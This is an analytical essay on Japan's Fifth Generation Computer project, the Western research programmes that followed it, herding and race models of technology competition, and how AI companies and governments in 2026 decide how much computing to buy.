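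These are Kahaner's rounded figures. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 engineers. People abroad often imagined a much bigger project. Keliher says IBM was spending more than £3 billion a year on research and development, so the whole Japanese project cost less than a tenth of what IBM spent in one year.

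The hardest problem, which appeared early, was running Prolog on many processors. Prolog searches by trying one possibility and backing up if it fails. With many processors, one may already have acted on a result that another has to withdraw. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a language called Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each rule starts with a test, or guard. Once a rule passes its test, the computer commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. KL1, the language for all the later machines, was based on Guarded Horn Clauses.

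Commitment made parallel programs manageable, but it gave up Prolog's automatic search. Suppose Hana also had a daughter, Mari, who had no children. Prolog would try Mari, fail, back up and try Ken. A KL1 program that committed to Mari would never find Yui, unless the programmer had written the search by hand. ICOT hoped to bring the search back later, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), but KL1 never fundamentally changed.

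The final machines passed 100 million LIPS, and the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum puts the figure at 150 million. This speed was near the bottom of the planned range, and the machines used hundreds of processors rather than 1,000, but ICOT had met its main target.

### What the foreign evaluators thought

In June 1992 ICOT held a workshop to evaluate the project. Uchida and Fuchi's *Preface* explains that ICOT sought the opinions of foreign researchers who had collaborated with it. Shapiro compared the event to psychological warfare, in which members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to persuade two MITI officials to keep ICOT open. Because these researchers were hardly neutral, their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

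The evaluators also praised parts of the project. David Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, noted that large parallel computers hardly existed when it began, and that ICOT had raised the speed of inference more than a thousandfold. He compared ICOT's achievement to climbing Everest. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, reported that the operating system, PIMOS, had about 133,000 lines of KL1. Many people had thought logic unsuitable for this kind of software. Some programs also got faster almost in proportion to the number of processors.

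The applications impressed the visitors less. ICOT had programs for legal reasoning, chip design, genetics and proving theorems, but nobody outside used them for real work. Bibel called the project an outstanding success but, in the same report, put its economic impact at "probably close to zero". Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had never believed in the grandest goals but had expected to see some of the technology in use. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, judged that the programs were of high quality but did nothing that people hadn't already done on ordinary computers.

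Shapiro's explanation was that ICOT's staff had written the applications in an artificial setting, whereas good applications come from people who need them. He concluded that the applications had shown logic programming to be practical, but not that it was better than other methods.

The evaluators disagreed about how MITI had run the project. Warren thought it had applied the rules of industrial development to basic research by fixing in advance the project's length, its phases and the machines it would deliver. Bibel admired this fixed plan because it let the researchers pursue a long-range goal without interruption. Warren is more convincing on the hardware, because ICOT kept building specialized machines after the reasons for them had weakened.

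Several evaluators thought the project's most lasting product was people. Evan Tick, an American who worked at ICOT for a year, wrote in the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick 1992) that engineers from competing companies got used to working together, and that an unusual number took doctorates or became professors. Treleaven went further and credited the project with spurring Japan's software industry to overtake Europe's. This is harder to believe of a centre with about 100 engineers, though he mainly meant that the launch persuaded companies to invest more in software.

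### How ordinary microprocessors caught up

The PSI and PIM processors had circuits for the operations that logic programs use most, such as checking what kind of data an item is. Such circuits made a big difference in the early 1980s but no longer did by 1992, at least for machines with one processor. The British logic programmer Keith Clark observed in his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) that the latest Prolog compilers ran about as fast on $5,000 workstations, which could also run all the other software people wanted.

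Part of the reason was that compilers, the programs that translate a language into a chip's instructions, had improved. They could work out in advance which checks a program could skip, so special circuits for doing those checks quickly mattered less.

The other part was economic. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, argued that a chip with a mass market earns enough to pay for constant improvement, even at tasks it isn't well suited to. Suppose a new chip costs $50 million to design. That comes to $50,000 per chip if its maker sells 1,000, but only $50 if it sells a million. The maker of the popular chip can therefore afford a new design every year or two.

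A special machine therefore has a limited life. If it starts out five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary chips improve by 50% a year, its lead lasts about four years, because

1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

If engineers spend three years of a machine's four-year lead building it, buyers get only one year of advantage. According to Kahaner's summary, the speed of a single ICOT processor quadrupled every three years. Ordinary chips improved just as quickly and were much cheaper.

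The parallel machines were harder to replace. Stickel said no better computer existed for ICOT's research in 1992, but Warren thought commercial parallel computers might come close if somebody moved the software to them. Since the software ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, hardly anyone abroad could try it. MITI made it free in 1992 and paid for two more years of work, partly to move KL1 to ordinary computers. ICOT closed in 1995.

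Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that the project's real impact would be on personal computers rather than supercomputers. He was half right, since cheap computers did have a huge impact over the next decade, but they used ordinary chips.

Bibel expected dedicated hardware to win eventually. The chips that now train AI models are also specialised, and they succeed because they have the enormous market that logic machines lacked.

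### Brute force or an elegant theory

The Fifth Generation was partly a brute-force project that sought speed by combining hundreds of processors. But the method it was scaling up was unproven, since nobody had written an operating system in a logic language or run one on a large parallel machine. The project's main bet was that one simple idea, deduction, could connect the hardware to the software and the software to human knowledge.

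If the theory was wrong, more processors could not have made up for it, because the number of possibilities in deduction grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a program has ten choices at each step, it must check up to 10^d combinations to look d steps ahead. A thousand processors let it look only three steps further in the same time, because 10³ = 1,000. Gallaire warned, more gently, that parallelism couldn't be the answer to every difficult problem. ICOT's programs also depended on people writing down the right facts and rules, and faster inference didn't speed that up.

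OpenAI's later bet on scaling differed mainly in resting on measured gains from larger models. ICOT met its speed target, but it had no target for usefulness and no comparable evidence that a machine making 100 million inferences per second would be more useful than one making a million.

MITI's next big computing programme, Real World Computing, gave neural networks a central place. Treleaven read the planning documents and thought the new plan was almost the old one with "logic" replaced by "neural networks".

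### Four programmes that followed

The table lists the four best-known Western programmes. MCC stands for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and ESPRIT for the European Strategic Programme of Research and Development in Information Technology.

| Programme | Budget | Technical choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–93 | About $1 billion of military money | Three military applications, with new chips and several kinds of parallel computer to support them | Progress in speech recognition and parallel computing, but no machine intelligence |
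| MCC, United States, from 1983 | Roughly $50–75 million a year from member companies | Chip packaging, design tools, software and AI | Some useful technology and spin-off companies, but members lost interest and voted in 2000 to wind it up |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983–88 | £350 million, of which the government promised £200 million | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and user interfaces | Closer links between companies and universities, but no revival of the industry |
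| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase 1984–88 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), half of it public | Chips, software, advanced information processing, office systems and factory automation | Lasting research links across borders, while Europe's computer makers went on losing ground |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran Strategic Computing. DARPA had paid for most American AI research since the 1960s, and its managers used the Japanese project to help persuade Congress to fund their plan. They wanted a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals run a battle. In tests, the vehicle could follow roads but had trouble with shadows and rough ground. By the late 1980s DARPA had cut back on AI and moved towards fast parallel computers for scientific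 work.

MCC was a consortium of companies rather than a government programme. William Norris, who ran the computer maker Control Data, brought the companies together in 1982 because none of them alone could match IBM or Japan. IBM did not join. American competition law made rivals nervous about sharing research until Congress relaxed it in 1984. MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand. Cyc later became a separate company and outlived MCC.

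Unlike the other programmes, ESPRIT was probably not started in reaction to the Fifth Generation project. Treleaven and Bibel describe it as a result of the Tokyo conference, but Keliher says that it came first and was in no way a response. The dates mostly support Keliher's account. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived the programme in 1979 because European companies were losing ground to America and Japan, and consultants were working on it by late 1980. The Japanese announcement could still have made the programme easier to fund, since its main phase began only in 1984.

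### How Britain changed the Japanese idea

Keliher's thesis follows Britain's Alvey programme from the start, so it shows how Britain reacted to Japan's Fifth Generation project and came to make a different bet.

Two British efforts to secure research funding were under way before the conference. In August 1981 two academics, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were lobbying for a British programme in knowledge-based systems, a euphemism for AI. In September the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas, from one of the council's laboratories, decided that the best way to resist the cut was to propose a large national programme.

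A month later a British team went to Tokyo and came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. In January 1982 its members joined a workshop chaired by Clarke. The workshop asked for £250 million over five years and a single focus on knowledge-based systems, much like Japan's.

Industry wanted different spending priorities. The government set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, who had spent years buying equipment for the armed forces. GEC, Plessey, ICL and other large companies had seats, but universities had none until after the first meeting. Clarke's workshop had assigned £30 million, or 12% of its budget, to research on knowledge-based systems. The committee cut this to £26 million, or 7% of a £352 million budget, while raising funding for chips from £65 million to £90 million and for software engineering from £30 million to £70 million. The member who prepared the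 section on chips told Keliher that he had reused a draft written for the European programme.

Ministers still used Japan's term for the technology. In July 1982 the industry minister John Butcher told Parliament that Britain's support for "fifth generation" technology was fragmentary and that he had appointed Alvey's committee to advise on it (Hansard, 1982).

Keliher concludes that the Alvey programme mostly served the short-term interests of big defence and telecommunications companies. Many of the people he interviewed had their own grievances, but the budgets support his conclusion. The programme also did little to save the companies it helped. GEC and the German company Siemens took over Plessey in 1989, and Fujitsu bought most of ICL in 1990.

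British planners were also reacting to a rival that looked bigger than it was. Keliher reports the cost of the Japanese plan as about £700 million, but MITI actually spent roughly a third of that, converted at 1992 exchange rates.

### What herding models predict

Economists have two standard explanations of why sensible people copy each other. One, from David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), is that managers care about their reputations. Able managers tend to agree because they see the same truth, while poor ones guess. Suppose half of all managers are able and the rest guess right half the time. If two managers make the same choice, an observer should raise the estimated chance that each is able from 50% to 60%. If they choose differently, the estimate should fall to 33%. A manager with private doubts may therefore copy a colleague, and they can share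 the blame if the project fails.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people may copy others even if they don't care about reputation. Suppose that several governments decide in turn whether to fund a technology. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see what the earlier ones did but not why. If the first two both invest, the third should invest even if its own hint is against investing, because two hints in favor outweigh one against. Every later government is in the same position, so none of their hints affect the outcome either.

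To see how often this goes wrong, assume that the technology is worthless and that a government follows its own hint when the evidence is balanced. Two misleading hints in a row start a mistaken rush to invest, with a chance of 1/9. Two correct ones start a general refusal, with a chance of 4/9. If the hints conflict, they cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that everyone ends up investing is therefore

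(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

If the governments had pooled their hints instead, the chance of a mistake would have shrunk towards zero as more of them joined in.

In both models, followers make the same choice as the leader. The big Western programmes didn't follow Japan's choice of technology, since none of them made logic programming its foundation. Two smaller laboratories came closer, the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, and Warren called them overseas counterparts of ICOT. But Gallaire, who ran the Munich centre in its early years, believed logic was the right choice for knowledge-based systems, so he may not have been following anyone.

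Herding does help explain how the West organised its research. Treleaven says European delegates came home from Tokyo thinking Japan had a fundamentally better way to run industrial research. In the following years, the normal form of public research funding in Europe became joint projects between competing companies on work too early to sell. Delegates had good reason to copy this way of organising research, because Japan's earlier joint projects had already produced successful chips, whereas nobody had yet seen an inference machine do anything useful.

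Microsoft, too, had already seen results from Google's technical route when it followed it in 2019.

### What a race model predicts

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

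Suppose there are two teams, and each knows that one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the other team can overtake only by being less careful than s − Δ. It will want to do so if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which means s > Δ / e

The leader therefore sets its level of care, s, no higher than Δ / e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In the model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make them less careful.

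The model was built for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, but its logic applies to any contest in which the first to finish takes nearly everything. Under the model, rivals in such a contest hurry, skip checks and keep their results secret. Very little of this happened in the 1980s. Britain announced its first major joint project under Alvey in April 1984, two and a half years after the Tokyo conference. ICOT published its work, welcomed foreign visitors and gave its software away. There was no single prize, because companies could sell good computers without having built the first intelligent one.

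People did talk as if there were a race. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan could take over the computer industry. Such warnings made doing nothing look riskier, but they gave no reason to prefer logic programming to better chips or a self-driving vehicle.

Those choices came from the people who were already asking for money. DARPA had military customers and the university laboratories it had funded for years. MCC had to offer its members technology they could use, and the Alvey committee had several chip makers on it. The Japanese announcement helped these groups get larger budgets, and they spent most of the money on work they already wanted to do. This explains the pattern better than herding or a race does.

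## How much loss a firm can survive, and what AI companies spend on computing

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why he had ordered less compute than his own forecasts seemed to require. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and nearly $10 billion in 2025. If that continued, it would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to order compute for late 2027 long before he could know whether revenue would cover it.

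In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei considered what would happen if he committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. He said that if revenue then came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. A much larger shortfall was easy to imagine, since fivefold growth instead of tenfold would bring revenue to only $250 billion.

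Between 2018 and 2022, the leading AI companies disagreed about whether more compute produces better models. They now mostly agree, but they still spend very different amounts on compute, partly because some can survive much larger losses than others.

### Sure of the technology, unsure of the revenue

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for many copies of an AI that matches Nobel Prize winners. He put the chance of this within ten years at 90%, and his hunch was that it would take only one or two years.

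Amodei was less sure how soon revenue would follow. Large companies have to get legal and security approval before they use a new tool, and when an AI invents a drug, regulators still have to approve it and factories have to make it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or at most five.

Under the simple decision rule, his high p and enormous V should justify an enormous C. But the rule leaves out how long the payoff takes to arrive, and a company that owes $1 trillion a year can run out of money before then even if it is right about both p and V.

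In his example, Anthropic spends all of its expected revenue on compute, which exaggerates the danger. In the same interview he described a healthier business that spends $100 billion on compute, half for serving customers and half for training, and takes in $150 billion in revenue. That company could still cover its compute bill if revenue fell a third short of the forecast. But if it had planned for revenue to grow tenfold a year for two years and got fivefold growth instead, revenue would be a quarter of the forecast and would not cover the bill.

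### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution didn't fit Amodei's predictions. He said that if he had a real country of geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for the laboratory that owned them. Patel thought Amodei's purchases made more sense for somebody who believed such AI was ten years away.

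Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more value than buying $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Amodei added that the industry as a whole was already on course to build roughly as much as Patel wanted. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would lead to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost at least $3 trillion a year.

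The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured gives Amodei some support, since it implies that raising training compute from $300 billion to $1 trillion would lower a model's prediction loss by only about 6%. But Patel was thinking mostly of running more copies of a finished model, and the second million geniuses might be nearly as useful as the first.

His objection also reveals an assumption behind Amodei's caution. If the AI could earn money by itself, revenue would come quickly, so Amodei must expect Anthropic to depend on ordinary customers, with the usual delays, for at least the first few years.

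### How Anthropic's bet went in 2026

For most of the year, demand grew faster than even the tenfold path. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is a rate of $68 billion a year. Steady tenfold growth, from $10 billion in January to $100 billion in December, would have put the rate at about $42 billion in the middle of that quarter.

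Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's purchases would not cover the full tenfold growth, and the company ran short of compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because it also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

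Amodei had said that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers then use compute it had meant for research. Anthropic underestimated demand but made a loss, presumably because it preferred to pay high prices rather than cut its research that far.

Anthropic had also been ordering much more computing capacity for later years. InterCapital lists deals from the spring of 2026 for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 to 2031. A third deal, with SpaceX, cost $1.25 billion a month, but either side could end it with 90 days' notice. By November, Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments outside that total.

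This total is spread over several years, whereas Amodei had ruled out spending a trillion dollars a year. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total falls due before the end of 2030. Half of the total, spread over a little more than four years, comes to about $105 billion a year, or roughly one and a half times Anthropic's current revenue. About $213.8 billion is in deals that are still conditional or include a right to terminate.

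Revenue therefore has to keep growing, but by much less than tenfold. It grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to a little under fivefold a year. At that pace, it would reach an annual rate of about $470 billion in the last quarter of 2027. Amodei was too cautious about 2026, but ordering $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027 would still look ruinous.

Anthropic's main weakness is that it would owe much of its compute bill even if its customers left. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay the next year's commitments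 twice over. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

### A rule for how much to order

A newsagent deciding how many papers to order each morning faces a simpler version of Amodei's problem. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and a customer who finds none left goes elsewhere. Economists call this the newsvendor problem. Francis Edgeworth solved a form of it in 1888 for banks deciding how much cash to keep.

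Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few, Co the cost of having one too many, and F(Q) the chance that demand turns out to be Q or less. One more unit is worth ordering as long as

Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q)

The two sides become equal when

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a shortage costs a company 1 per unit and a surplus costs 4, the company should buy for the 20th percentile of its demand forecast, because 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5. Demand has a 20% chance of falling below that level. A second company with the costs reversed should buy for the 80th percentile. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 500, the first company orders 180 and the second orders 420, although both have the same forecast and the same opinion of the technology.

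In Amodei's sketch of a healthy AI business, $50 billion of compute for customers brings in $150 billion. Each missing dollar of compute therefore costs the firm $2 of profit, and each unneeded dollar wastes $1. With these figures the rule gives 2/3, which means a large order, enough to meet demand at the 67th percentile of the firm's forecast.

If a company can buy the missing compute later at one and a half times the normal price, each dollar of compute it lacks costs only an extra 50 cents, and the rule's answer changes to the 33rd percentile. Anthropic's third quarter shows that short-term compute was available in 2026, though at a price high enough to hurt.

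### Why the risk of ruin calls for more caution

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit, so it counts a $100 billion loss as ten times as bad as a $10 billion loss. For a company with only $50 billion, the larger loss is much worse than that, because the company would go bankrupt and lose its future earnings too.

Suppose each unit of compute costs 1 and brings in 2 if a customer uses it, and demand again lies between 100 and 500. A shortage and a surplus both cost 1 per unit, so under the rule the company orders 300, which gives an average profit of 200. In the worst case, demand is 100, revenue is 200 and the company loses 100. A company with reserves of 100 can survive that loss. One with reserves of 20 fails whenever demand is below 140, which happens 10% of the time. To eliminate that risk, it can order at most 220, which lowers its average profit to 184.

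The poorer company gives up 16 to avoid a 10% chance of ruin. That is a good trade if its future is worth more than 160, which is less than one year's average profit. AI companies also have to place a new order every year, and with a 10% chance of ruin each time, a company has only a 59% chance of lasting five years.

Amodei told Patel that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to get into financial trouble. If he meant that it would be safe even in a 10th-percentile scenario, Anthropic could still be buying for more than 10th-percentile demand. In the example, the company with reserves of 20 orders 300, the 50th percentile of demand, and can only just pay its bills if demand comes in at the 10th percentile.

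Shareholders may want their company to take more risk than this, because they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, while their potential gains have no limit. Lenders and suppliers want it to take less, because they are left with unpaid bills if it fails.

### What the richest companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have large, profitable businesses to fall back on. Their capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table uses figures collected in Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure.

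| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Main use of the new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Negative | Cloud computing for customers |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | Google Cloud, its own models and products |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive | Cloud computing for customers, including OpenAI |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Negative | Advertising and its own AI models |

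Even these companies are now close to the limit of what they can fund themselves. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It also has $1.08 trillion of future commitments (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), which is more than Anthropic has, but it is in much less danger because it made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter.

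Several chief executives have said that buying too little is the greater risk. Sundar Pichai said so on an earnings call in July 2024, explaining that Google could use any surplus elsewhere in the company, which makes Co small in the ordering rule. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta risked more by being late to superintelligence. He was in effect claiming that Cu is enormous, and as Meta's controlling shareholder he can act on that claim.

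Amazon's argument is more ordinary. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity was here now and "We can fund this plan". He expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence on these calls, found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Their public case for the spending is that they can rent out the computers, which doesn't depend on AI reaching any particular level of ability.

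Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that customers wanted more than the company could supply. She disclosed that about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue came from OpenAI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business are counting on at least $389.9 billion from Anthropic. The risks to AI laboratories and their suppliers are therefore linked, because if a big laboratory couldn't pay, its suppliers would lose a major customer just when spare compute was hardest to sell.

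Meta shares some of the cost with partners. It owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. It has also borrowed money, including $30 billion in bonds in October 2025.

### OpenAI bets with other people's money

OpenAI has made one of the largest bets relative to its income. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times the annualized revenue he expected by the end of that year. He argued that having too little compute was both more likely and more dangerous for OpenAI than having too much. In February 2026 the company gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion, but for a shorter period ending in 2030.

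Unlike Alphabet, OpenAI has no profitable older business. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked 2025 accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts the adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

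Investors have covered the difference so far. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI. That would last about two and a half years at the third quarter's rate of loss, but less if the company keeps increasing its orders. OpenAI can therefore sustain its losses only as long as investors are willing to fund them, and their willingness can change much faster than a data centre contract.

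### Apple holds back

Apple could afford to spend as much as any of them. In its 2025 financial year, its operations produced about $111 billion in cash, and it used about $90 billion to buy back its own shares. Its capital expenditure was $12.7 billion, up from $11.1 billion in 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent six times what Apple had spent in all of its 2025 financial year.

The ordering rule can explain this, but fear of ruin can't. Apple sells devices and rents part of the computing it needs from other companies. In January 2026 it announced that the next version of its own AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year. If Apple can rent a leading model that cheaply, it loses little by not having built one, so its Cu is small.

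Apple's beliefs about AI may also have played a part. In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the reasoning of leading models broke down on harder puzzles. But the paper doesn't necessarily reflect the company's view, and Apple's decision to pay for Gemini suggests that it considers the models useful.

### Investors change the limits in autumn 2026

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's revenue had doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its shares fell nearly 13% the next day, erasing more than $500 billion of its market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), which blamed disappointing advertising revenue as well as capital spending. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about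 12% below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI spending and what it would earn, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't reduce its cash, but it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive. After a 13% drop, Alphabet would have to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. This matters more than it used to because the company announced in June that it would raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Five years ago, it could have paid for its data centres from its own profits, whatever its share price.

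Investors were still willing to back some AI companies. Two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The offer price works out at about $83, above the $70 to $78 the company had estimated two days earlier in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

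The sale increased Anthropic's reserves by more than half, so the company can survive a larger mistake. The new shareholders have little say in how it uses the money, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The new shareholders can restrain the company mainly by refusing to buy more shares when it next sells them.

It is too early to tell whether the sell-off will reduce spending. The four big companies gave their plans for 2026 in October, before the worst of the sell-off. Fitzgerald quotes three of them on 2027, and all three expected to spend more. Chip makers' shares fell further than most, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, so some investors evidently expect spending cuts.

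### What would make each bet right

Alphabet's bet depends on its computers earning back their cost before they wear out. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest goes on data centres. If the buildings last 20 years on average, the $200 billion it is spending in 2026 will add about $25 billion a year in depreciation. Google Cloud's annual revenue rate is already more than $60 billion higher than in autumn 2025. Electricity and staff costs use up a good part of that increase, and some of the revenue comes from customers like Anthropic that are making risky bets of their own. Still, Alphabet's spending looks reasonable so far.

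Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth in 2027 and 2028 gives Amazon a clear target. Microsoft's bet depends more on whether OpenAI pays its bills. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse models to fall more than tenfold within a year. Investors will therefore know by late 2027 whether that forecast was right, but they may not yet know whether people will pay for the product.

OpenAI needs its revenue to start growing quickly again while investors will still cover its losses. If it has to cancel large orders or sell itself to a supplier, it bought too much computing, even if the technology does everything Altman hoped. Survival alone would not prove that its spending was prudent, since a company that takes a 10% chance of ruin usually survives.

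Anthropic was right to be cautious if its revenue falls well short of the tenfold path in 2027 and the customers it couldn't serve in 2026 come back. If those customers have moved to competitors for good, the shortage cost Anthropic much more than the premium it paid for short-term compute.

Apple benefits from its restraint as long as several companies sell models about as good as the best. If only one or two companies can still afford to train such models, they could charge Apple far more than $1 billion a year or keep their best models for their own phones.

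## How chips, industry and policy shape national AI strategies

American AI companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for and suppliers can make, but the US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. China has also put more of its effort into using AI in factories, cars and robots.

The simplest explanation is that China is doing what it can with the chips it has. But its leaders may also have a different idea of what AI is for, or they may have come to believe in the kind of AI that suits a country with many factories and few chips. Each explanation implies something different about what Chinese companies would do if the chip shortage ended.

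### Five national bets

| | Public commitment | Who pays for most of it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Tax relief, faster permits and federal land (July 2025) | Private companies | The most capable models, and computing to rent out |
| China | "AI+" targets for 2027 and 2030, and a state AI fund of about ¥60 billion ($8 billion) | Technology companies, with state help | Use of AI throughout the economy, and self-reliance |
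| European Union | €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories (2025) | Governments and companies together | Large computing centres on European soil |
| Japan | ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and robotics (draft budget for fiscal 2026) | Government and domestic companies | Japanese models, especially for industry |
| United Arab Emirates | A 5-gigawatt data-centre campus (May 2025) | State-linked companies and American partners | A place among the main suppliers of computing |

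In the United States, private companies carry nearly all the financial risk of AI investment. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital expenditure of between $720 billion and $740 billion for the year. The federal government mostly lowers costs and removes delays. A law of 4 July 2025 lets companies deduct the full price of servers from their taxable income at once. For a company that pays 21% tax and discounts future money by 8% a year, doing this instead of spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves about 3% of the price, which is too little to explain spending on this scale. Later that month, an executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for big data centres and to offer them federal land.

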